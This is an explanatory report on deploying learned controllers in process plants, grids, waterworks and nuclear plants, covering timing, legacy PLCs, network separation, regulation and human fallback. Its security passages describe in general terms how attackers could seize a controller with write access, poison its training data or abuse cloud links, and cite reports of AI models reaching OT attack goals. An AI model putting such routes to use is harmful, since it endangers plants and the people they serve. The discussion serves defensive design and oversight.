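Operators keep their skills through practice. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that is impossible, time on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but operators need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can prepare people for faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general ways of solving problems. An owner who trained a policy in simulation already has a simulator, but its errors would then affect the operators'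 training as well as the policy's.

Training operators to override a controller costs more per intervention when the controller is better, because operators intervene less often. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training. Any estimate of a learned controller's savings should include this cost.

### When automatic fallback is safer

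Critics argue that human override gives false comfort on a fast process and that the money would be better spent on automatic protection. Bainbridge largely agreed. She wrote that if a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever the expense, and that if no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Plasma control in a tokamak, for example, is far too fast for a person. The tank's 75 seconds give an operator little more chance to intervene, whereas an interlock at 1.7 m needs only a working gauge and a fast-closing valve.

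Defenders of override reply that automatic protection handles only the failures its designers foresaw. At Taum Sauk, where the backup probes did not stop the pumps, a person who compared the reservoir's sensors with the gauge in the pipe could have prevented the disaster. But nobody acted on the gauge's reading, although there were hours to do so, which shows that even an operator with enough time must first notice the problem.

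Abbas and colleagues propose a program that uses the control system's logs to predict whether the operator will cope and, if not, suggests automating part of the task. Such predictions are still unreliable. Amazu and colleagues describe earlier work in which the best programs classified a crew's workload correctly 61% of the time and a single operator's about 72% of the time.

As a compromise, Bainbridge suggested dividing the response between the system and the operator. If a failure calls for more actions than a person can take in the time available, the system takes some automatically and a well-practised operator takes the rest. In the tank example, the interlock would shut the inlet within seconds. At a demand of 0.4, the operator would then have more than half an hour to find out why the inflow stuck and restore the supply before the level fell to 0.2 m.

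## Old equipment, timing and network separation

Even if the tank's owner has a good policy, backed by a proof, a safety filter and a trained operator, the policy still has to run on a computer that can read the gauge and adjust the valve in time. In many plants, the equipment for this is at least a decade older than the policy's software, and engineers have deliberately cut it off from the networks that AI software often depends on.

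### Old controllers and poor records

Office computers last three to five years, according to Stouffer and colleagues, but OT components often last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. Many have only enough memory and computing power for their original job, and adding more may be impossible.

Any PLC could run the tank's formula, u = 1.6 − h. A network with ten inputs and two layers of 256 units needs about 68,000 multiplications for each decision, which would take 68 ms on an old PLC that does a million a second. A PLC repeatedly reads all its inputs, runs its program and writes all its outputs. Each cycle is called a scan, and *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) gives 1 to 100 ms as the typical length. If the network shares a program with the interlock that shuts the inlet, every scan takes 68 ms longer, and the interlock's slower response could matter on a fast machine, though it doesn't on a water tank.

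Connecting a separate computer is also difficult. Manufacturers have built PLCs as closed product families that work poorly with one another, and *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) says AI enters them mainly through engineering tools or interfaces specific to one vendor. A plant with controllers from three vendors may therefore need three different connections. According to Stouffer and colleagues, a vendor may withdraw support if the owner installs third-party software without approval, much as the heat pump in Indiana could have lost its warranty. Any change to the PLC's program also needs testing, and often a planned outage.

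Old equipment also leaves poor records. CISA lists proprietary formats, separated data stores and the difficulty of capturing rare safety-related events among the problems. For example, the tank's historian might keep only hourly averages. With a worn pump, a 45-minute demand peak lowers the level from 0.74 to 0.19 m, below the safe set, before demand returns to normal and the tank starts to refill. The average for that hour is about 0.36 m, which looks safe, so a policy trained on this log would have no example of the tank running too low.

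### Deadlines

A real-time system must respond by a deadline, which may be microseconds or minutes away. A late response counts as a failure, so the longest delay matters more than the average. Variation in the delay from one decision to the next is called jitter.

Some of the shortest measured deadlines in industrial equipment are in magnetic levitation, where coils hold up a moving carrier that would otherwise fall or tip over. In *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System*, Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) trained neural networks to imitate a commercial controller that issues new commands every 250 microseconds. They timed networks of three sizes on one core of an industrial PC, running each a million times.

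| Network | Longest time, optimized code | Longest time, plain code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 units | 137 µs | 965 µs |
| 4 layers of 256 units | 242 µs | 1,934 µs |
| 2 layers of 512 units | 478 µs | 3,717 µs |

The largest network misses the deadline. All three networks miss it on a processor without instructions that handle several numbers at once, and an older controller may not have them.

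A million runs is also a short test, covering just over four minutes at 4,000 decisions a second. By the 3/n rule, a million runs without a miss are still compatible with one miss every 83 seconds. The true rate is probably far lower, because a network does the same calculations every time and this one had a processor core reserved for it. But the middle network had only 8 µs to spare.

*State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) reports that a learned policy on the EXL-50U tokamak took 0.056 ms on average and 0.413 ms at most, within the 1 ms control cycle. The longest delay was about seven times the average, so a designer who looked only at the average might have chosen too short a cycle.

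Results like these require special software. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026), about the British tokamak MAST-U, reports avoiding the ordinary Python interface for running neural networks because its delays are long and irregular. Even faster control loops use chips whose circuits engineers configure for one calculation. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, gives these chips' delays as nanoseconds to microseconds, and *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) reports a delay of a few microseconds for a controller that ran on a real accelerator.

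Language models are thousands of times slower. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) estimates that models with 30 to 70 billion parameters take 200 ms to several seconds per answer on one high-end graphics processor. Smaller models can be faster if developers train them to give short answers. In *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026), such training cut the time to produce a flight command from about 2 seconds to about 0.1 seconds.

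*Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small local model on simulated temperature control. The model averaged 3.84 seconds per decision, compared with 4.50 for GPT-4o and 6.28 for DeepSeek-V3. A program checked each answer against the action prescribed by a set of expert rules, and these times include retries. The rules alone would have given that action almost at once, so although the test measures the model's speed, it doesn't show why a plant would need the model.

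Real equipment adds a further delay. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a cloud language model controlling two small heaters took 11 to 73 seconds per decision, with an average of 34. The heaters kept warming while the model computed, so its proposals no longer matched the latest readings and it had to try again. The model's average temperature error was about a third larger than that of a PID loop. On the tank, a 73-second decision would have missed the one-minute deadline. With the inlet fully open and a demand of 0.4, the level would have risen by 19 cm before the new command arrived.

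Distance sets a minimum delay for any cloud service. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so the round trip to a data centre 1,000 km away takes at least 10 ms, before any delay from computing or network congestion.

| Loop | Time for one decision | Small network on site | Large language model | Small network in a distant cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic levitation drive | 0.25 ms | Yes, with optimized code | No | No |
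| PLC loop | 1 to 100 ms | Usually, on a modern processor | No | Only the slower loops, and not dependably |
| Protection relay, which trips a breaker after an electrical fault | Typically 20 to 40 ms, or one to two cycles of a 50 Hz supply | Fast enough, but this is protection, not control | No | No |
| The tank | 1 minute | Yes | Usually | Yes, while the link works |
| Supervisory optimization at Darmstadt or Google | 3 to 5 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the link works |

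Timing requirements do little to explain slow adoption in process plants. Most of the savings in the published cases come from decisions made minutes apart, and even a modest computer can run a small neural network that often.

### Why plants separate their networks

Plants keep their control networks apart from office networks and the internet partly because old equipment has few defences of its own. Stouffer and colleagues note that many operational technology (OT) systems lack encryption or password protection. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners abroad, adds that manufacturers no longer issue security updates for obsolete products. If owners can't fix the equipment, the boundary around it becomes the main defence. An intruder who gets past it can do physical damage as well as steal data.

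Network separation also keeps ordinary faults from spreading. The software update that shut down the Hatch nuclear plant involved no attacker. NCSC asks owners to check whether the failure of a business system could stop a physical process.

NCSC recommends copying the historian's data one way into the buffer network between the control and office networks. Office staff can then query the copy without connecting to the original.

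A learned controller makes this arrangement harder to maintain in three ways. Measurements have to leave the plant for its developers to retrain it or watch for drift, new versions of its neural network have to come in, and the controller needs write access, meaning permission to change a setpoint or move a valve. Model predictive control (MPC) also needs write access, but it normally runs on site, and engineers rarely change its model. The Trane system, by contrast, retrained its neural networks every day.

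### Where to run the model

| Design | What regularly crosses the boundary | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the PLC or another controller | New versions of the model | No other computer between gauge and valve | Little computing power |
| On a server in the control network | New versions of the model, and data for training elsewhere | Runs larger models, and keeps working if the internet fails | One more computer with write access to maintain and protect |
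| In the cloud, with one-way data export | Data going out | Nobody outside can send a command | No closed-loop control |
| In the cloud, with a two-way link | Data going out, commands coming in | The vendor can run and update any model | Control depends on the link, which is also a route to the valve |

According to CISA, some modern PLCs and small industrial computers already run light, pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies. But CISA warns that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, so an owner who wants to keep the model on site should ask about this before buying one.

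With a two-way link, the owner has to plan for the link to fail. If the tank's PLC holds the last command, and that command was 2.0 with a demand of 0.4, the tank leaves the safe set in five minutes. The PLC could instead switch to its own PI loop whenever no new command has arrived for two minutes. By then a level that started at 1.0 m would have risen to 1.32 m, which leaves the loop enough room to recover. A cloud service that writes only setpoints is safer, because a local loop keeps controlling the level to the last setpoint it received.

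### Why one-way export cannot close the loop

The strictest form of one-way export uses a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, so a faulty setting or a stolen password can't reverse the flow.

Closed-loop control needs a path from the gauge to the controller and another from the controller to the valve. If the controller is in the cloud, a data diode leaves the first path open but blocks the second. The cloud model can still compare the tank's level with its predictions and warn the owner that the pump is worn. It can also recommend an inflow of 0.8, but an operator has to read the recommendation on an office computer and enter it in the control room. Entering settings by hand could work for slow adjustments like those at Yokkaichi, but not for a controller that acts every minute.

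Adding a second diode in the opposite direction would restore the path to the valve, but it would also give an attacker a way in. A more common compromise is a connection that only a computer inside the plant can open. The NCSC recommends that all connections start from the inside, so that the plant does not have to accept incoming ones. This reduces exposure, but data can flow both ways once the connection is open. If the plant's computer fetches a new setpoint every minute from a cloud service that an attacker has taken over, it will fetch whatever setpoint the attacker has put there.

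With one-way export, the owner can still train a controller outside and run it inside. The data leave through the diode, the developers retrain the network, and an engineer tests the new version and installs it by hand. The network with 68,000 multiplications takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so it is easy to carry in. An owner could repeat this process a few times a year, but daily retraining would be too much work, so a policy that depends on frequent updates would become outdated as the plant changes.

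### Security of the controller itself

A learned controller with write access gives attackers a new target. An attacker who takes it over can move valves without altering the PLC's program, and the commands may look normal because the controller routinely sends similar ones. Falsified readings can also cause it to send wrong commands, as they can with any controller.

Data poisoning, or tampering with training data, is a threat specific to learned models. It can do harm long after the intruder has gone, because retraining builds the false records into the model. Testing on the same records may not reveal the problem, so the owner needs to keep some test data where whoever supplies the training data cannot change it. CISA also notes that a central store of operating data could help an attacker plan more precise damage, and that a model may retain sensitive process data from its training.

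Security standards do not yet fully cover controllers that have more computing power and more connections. The US National Security Agency (NSA) compared a government set of security requirements for these "smart controllers" with an industry set and found gaps between them.

Recent news about AI and industrial networks mostly concerns attackers' use of AI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives in an isolated laboratory copy of a factory network. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which the attackers used commercial AI models, though investigators found no evidence that they had compromised the control systems. Neither report mentions a learned controller, but both matter to an owner who is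 considering one, because more capable attackers make it riskier to open a path through the network boundary.

Limits in the PLC reduce what an attacker can do after taking over the learned controller. If the PLC accepts only setpoints from 0.8 to 1.2 m and runs its own loop, the earlier proof for the tank covers every sequence of accepted setpoints, including malicious ones. The proof no longer holds if the attacker can also change the limits. The owner therefore has to let the learned controller write only that one setpoint, but some old protocols were designed without passwords and cannot enforce this restriction.

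## Rules and practice in power, water and nuclear plants

Owners of power stations, waterworks and reactors have to satisfy regulators as well as engineers, but few regulators have written rules specifically for learned controllers. Instead, there is mostly voluntary guidance, a European law whose main duties do not apply yet, and older rules about who may operate and change equipment.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

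On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, together representing seven countries, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). Its four principles are that owners should understand the risks of AI, check that it suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, which bears on the economic case for learned controllers, the agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology already meets their needs before they choose AI. The NSA, one of the agencies, summarizes this as adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). An owner whose PID loop already holds the tank at 1.0 m would probably keep that loop.

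The table sets the agencies' examples of AI use against the degrees of authority.

| Level | Examples of AI use | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Supplying data to train models | None |
| 1, local controllers | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, maintaining a known safe state | Monitoring, and perhaps some control |
| 2, local supervision | Warning operators of early signs of equipment faults | Monitoring |
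| 3, whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators | Monitoring and advice |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Improving workflows, detecting threats in OT and IT data | Monitoring |

Only the level 1 examples come close to direct control.

The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, for safety reasons and because AI may respond too late. They also warn that a problem can get worse before operators notice it. They do not ban such control, and where AI does change the control logic, they suggest thresholds at which a person has to step in. For instance, the tank's controller might choose any setpoint from 0.8 to 1.2 m by itself but need an operator's approval to fill the tank higher before a peak.

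Approval is little help on a process as fast as the tank, which can overflow in 75 seconds. The agencies' advice on fallback suits it better. They want every process that AI runs to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and owners to decide in advance what triggers the switch. On the tank, the PLC could hand control to its PI loop whenever the level leaves the 0.6 to 1.4 m range. Owners should also include AI system failure in their safety and incident procedures.

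The agencies' firmest warning is that large language models, which can invent plausible but false information, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This leaves open whether a language model may write setpoints for a plant with separate protection, as in the simulated distillation column, though the general advice on active control would still apply.

Even monitoring can mislead operators. The agencies ask owners to compare how often a program raises false alarms with how often real faults occur, and they describe a fictional program meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. Suppose the program catches 95% of coming failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the months when nothing is wrong. If a generator fails once in ten years, or 120 months, the chance of a correct alarm in any month is 0.95/120, or 0.8%, while the chance of a false one is about 5%. Roughly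 six of every seven alarms are therefore false, although the program seems accurate.

All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly written for office IT. They thank six companies by name for contributing: BP and five that sell networking or security products.

No revised version seems to have followed. The nearest thing to a successor is a guide on "zero trust" in OT from CISA and four partner agencies, described in CSO Online's *Dismantle implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators* (2026). It recommends that owners assume attackers are already inside the network and check every access request. A learned controller would have to prove its identity each time it wrote a setpoint, but the guide does not replace the advice on when AI should control anything.

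### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. For infrastructure, its Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned controller in a waterworks therefore counts as high-risk under this list only if it is intended as a safety component.

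The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, gives a narrower description for infrastructure: systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

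A network that predicts an overflow and shuts the tank's inlet is a safety component under both the recital and the definition. A network that sets the inflow every minute is harder to classify. The tank can't work without it, so it does not fit the recital, but its failure could flood a building or cut off a town's water, so it may well fit the definition. A network that only writes setpoints, within limits that the PLC enforces, is more likely to fall outside both. Engineers would choose that design for safety anyway, and it may also reduce the legal work.

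The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. For infrastructure, the provider can generally assess its own compliance without an outside body. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. This rule resembles the model change protocol in TR 5469.

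These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products with their own EU safety laws, such as pressure equipment, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The delay may have a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The Act treats systems intended for public authorities separately. A private water company could install a learned controller in 2027 and never come under the duties. If it later retrained the network, it would have to determine whether this counted as a significant change in design.

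### Forecasts and advice in grid control rooms

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Much of this balancing is already automatic. A conventional feedback loop called automatic generation control sends new setpoints to power stations every few seconds. Every few minutes, an optimization program performs economic dispatch, which means finding the cheapest way to divide production among the stations within the limits of the lines. A machine-learning program could forecast demand for dispatch, advise the people in the control room, or take over dispatch.

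Transmission companies mostly report the first two uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists more accurate forecasts and real-time recommendations to operators among the benefits. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, concluded from its experiments that AI has enormous potential but will take time to deliver it. According to Wills in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, companies use AI in power stations to analyse operating data, find equipment faults, predict when maintenance is needed and help operators decide faster.

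RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes one possible exception. Grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening the switches around it. An AI that did this would be controlling equipment, but the article doesn't explain whether the AI opens the switches or only finds the fault.

Several trials of operator support are under way. The American power-industry research institute EPRI lets people test an assistant that ranks alarms and answers questions about them in plain English (EPRI, 2026). Germany's Fraunhofer institute has presented an assistant for control-room staff that does not intervene in grid operation (VDE, 2026). The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools from Amazon in a laboratory control centre, and one of its researchers wants to "augment human oversight" (AZoM,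 *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*). A vendor's system described in Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) has somewhat more freedom, because an AI agent runs the grid-analysis programs itself and then briefs the operators.

North American rules do not clearly forbid closed-loop dispatch by a machine-learning program. NERC, which writes the mandatory reliability standards, requires real-time grid operators to hold its certificate, but they may use automatic controls, such as automatic generation control. NERC's papers on AI in real-time operation are not standards and are not binding. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools that would manage grid operations as well as support operators. AI may therefore not stay limited to advising operators.

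RAND's modelling suggests that learned control would save more in buildings than in the grid's control room. In a simulation of a very cold week in Europe, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%, while automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing. A faulty building controller also does much less harm than a faulty grid controller, at least if it is the only one to fail.

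RAND's researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a grid and found that performance began to decline as more of the grid's operators gained AI, a problem that a test of one controller would miss. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to respond to the unexpected ones. These results come from a working paper, and because they are simulated, they give little indication of when the effect would appear on a real grid. Still, they suggest that approving controllers one company at a time may not be enough.

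### The grid-control competitions

Researchers have tried full closed-loop control in Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions launched by the French transmission operator RTE and its partners (*Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026). An agent has to keep a simulated grid running, largely by changing how lines, generators and loads connect at substations. This method, called topology control, can relieve an overloaded line without changing any generator's output.

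Suppose two 50 MW generators at one substation supply a town that uses 100 MW. A direct line and a detour lead to the town, and each can carry 60 MW. The detour has twice the reactance, which is an alternating-current line's opposition to flow, so the direct line carries two-thirds of the power. The loading ratio is

ρ = power on the line / the line's limit

and a line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. The operator can split the substation's busbar, the conductor that joins everything there, so that each generator feeds its own line.

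| Busbar | Direct line | ρ | Detour | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 66.7 MW | 1.11 | 33.3 MW | 0.56 |
| Split | 50 MW | 0.83 | 50 MW | 0.83 |

The split removes the overload, but operators must also satisfy the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. Neither layout meets this criterion. If a line fails after the split, the town loses half its supply. If the direct line fails while the busbar is joined, the detour carries 100 MW and its ρ rises to 1.67.

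Finding good layouts is difficult because there are so many. A substation that connects ten elements (lines, generators and loads), each to one of two busbars, has 2⁹ = 512 distinct layouts. Three such substations have about 134 million combined layouts. An RL policy does its searching during training and can then choose a layout quickly.

The first competition ran for six weeks from May 2019 and used a small grid with 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that agents had to run the grid for several days in five-minute steps, and that the organizers judged them on ten secret scenarios. The leading entries all beat simple baselines, and those that used RL did best. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the winning team trained its policy to imitate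 examples, then improved it with RL. The 2020 grid was much more complex, yet a research team with no knowledge of power systems produced a satisfactory controller.

That result is encouraging, but a team could do well in the competitions by mastering the simulator, and the Darmstadt heating network showed how far even a calibrated simulator can mislead. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) raises a further obstacle, which is that operators have to be able to audit what a controller recommends. The competition scores do not show that they can.

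### What grid operators did with the results

RTE has mostly worked on assistants for human operators. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) set out guidelines for developing and testing one, and TU Delft's slides on the 2023 competition describe the goal as an assistant for human operators. One edition of the competition asked agents to warn the operator when they were unsure, and counted each warning against a limit on the operator's attention.

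RTE and TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, are partners in a European research project, AI4REALNET (2026), which offered its grid assistant, AINETUS, to the open-source group LF Energy. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the software is now available and shows operators its recommendations so that they can assess them. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project's test plan has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, and includes programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. These tests are more demanding than a contest on normal operation would be, but the conditions are still simulated.

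A team in a smaller French project built a prototype that learned by imitating expert operators. According to danglive, a participant in *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, the team is developing it into a dispatching assistant, partly to preserve the knowledge of operators who are about to retire.

TenneT has a tool for real congestion problems that relies on optimization rather than a learned policy. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it recommends topology changes to operators for the next day or later the same day. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, by Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), has since proposed two search methods for day-ahead planning. One enumerates the options exactly, and the other improves a set of candidate plans by repeatedly varying them and selecting among them. Both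 weigh the worst line loading after the loss of any one component against other goals, such as fewer switching actions.

The time available probably explains TenneT's choice. An agent in the competition acts every five minutes, but a day-ahead planner has hours to search, so speed, RL's main advantage over optimization here, matters much less. An explicit search can also show the operator several plans and the cost of each. *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), from the software company Artelys, describes the company's competition entry and its work for TenneT on a tool that computes day-ahead plans for operators.

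*Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project that is trying to combine the approaches. The project plans to speed up power-flow calculations with neural networks, select grid layouts with reinforcement learning and other methods, and test the result on real grids. Its final aim, too, is a program that makes recommendations in a control room.

NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, reviewed such tools and found them used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. They were not connected to the grid companies' energy-management systems or SCADA. A simplified power-flow calculation was fast enough for overloaded lines, but methods using the full calculation were still too slow for planning within a day or between days. No transmission operator appears to have let a policy from the competitions operate real switches.

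### Waterworks

Waterworks are the closest real counterpart to the tank, but they have the least public evidence. Measured results from learned controllers in full-size treatment works or pumping networks are hard to find. Pumping looks like a good candidate because a learned controller can fill tanks when electricity is cheap, but model predictive control (MPC) can do the same with a demand forecast. A trial comparing the two is needed to show how much learning would add.

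Treatment is riskier than pumping because a level gauge cannot detect water of the wrong quality. At 1.0 m the tank holds 10 m³, and at a demand of 0.6 m³ per minute the water stays in it for about 17 minutes on average. If a controller upstream added far too much chlorine, customers would be drinking it long before an operator relying on hourly samples found out. CISA and its partners explicitly include wastewater treatment and systems that deliver chemical agents in their definition of physical safety.

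The US has no federal ban specific to machine-learning control of waterworks. Water companies do have the joint guidance, which WaterISAC, their security body, shared the day after it was published. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) added a warning that attackers increasingly target operational technology. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to safety components in water supply.

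Water facilities in the SANS survey that could not run manually, or were unsure whether they could, would find it difficult to follow the agencies' call for fallback. They could still switch from a learned controller to an ordinary control loop, but only if the fault had not also disabled the control system.

### Nuclear plants

In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They ask developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and how much harm its failure could do. Under this approach, a program that moves control rods needs far more scrutiny than one that searches maintenance records. The paper offers principles and does not create new rules.

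The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, distinguishes four levels of autonomy in its strategic plan for AI, from insight (a program informs a human decision) through collaboration and operation to full autonomy. Publicly known uses of AI are near the bottom of that scale. At Diablo Canyon in California, for example, staff use generative AI to search the plant's documents.

Existing US rules make higher levels of autonomy difficult to introduce in nuclear plants, but do not ban them. Only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power, though reactors do have conventional automatic controls. A plant can make many changes without prior approval, but it needs approval for any change that more than minimally raises the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety. The owner of a learned controller would struggle to show that it stays within this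 limit, since even years of operation without a failure are little evidence that failures are as rare as nuclear equipment requires. The owner would therefore probably have to apply for approval, and nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence needed to support the application.

None of the three regulators appears to have publicly approved or refused a learned controller for a reactor in 2025 or 2026. The lack of refusals may only mean that nobody has applied.

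### Is adoption outrunning oversight?

Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the operational technology security company Dragos, thinks adoption is too fast. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he writes that factories, electricity grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some owners are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mines. He argues that pressure from boards and investors shortens testing and reduces scrutiny of new vendors. He gives no figures for how many plants have moved AI into the control loop, and Dragos sells the kind of monitoring he recommends.

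Evidence from grid control rooms does not support his claim about speed. After seven years of competitions, transmission companies use AI mainly for forecasts and advice, and TenneT's topology tool relies on optimization. Nuclear plant operators have been even more cautious, and there is too little evidence from the water sector to judge the claim there.

Learned controllers may be more likely to appear at batteries, solar farms and wind farms than in control rooms. These sites have many different owners, and each is small enough to attract little attention from a regulator. Learned controllers already run cooling in data centres and commercial buildings, where the owner decides how much authority to give them. Many small sites can together have a large effect. If 1,000 batteries of 1 MW each ran the same faulty policy, they could all switch from charging to discharging at once, a swing of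 2,000 MW, more than most power stations produce. Lee reports that attackers struck distributed energy equipment in Poland in December 2025. The attack did not depend on AI in the equipment, but it shows that such sites are already targets.

Lee's claim about oversight is stronger, because oversight can fall behind even slow adoption. The joint guidance is voluntary, and the EU has postponed its requirements. New York state auditors who examined utilities' use of AI warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

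The evidence for his main remedy, more monitoring inside OT networks, is weaker. Dragos found that companies with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. But companies that pay for such monitoring probably also have more security staff and better plans, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference. Ransomware is also a different problem from a learned controller that gradually stops matching its plant. Still, investigators need records of what a controller measured and commanded, whatever went wrong. CISA and its partners also want logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

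Apart from attacks, Lee also describes the risk that a vendor may go out of business if investment in AI falls sharply, and that its service may stop overnight. A controller in the vendor's cloud would then stop too, and the plant would immediately need its conventional control loop. A controller on the plant's own server would keep running, but there might be nobody left to retrain it when the pump wears.
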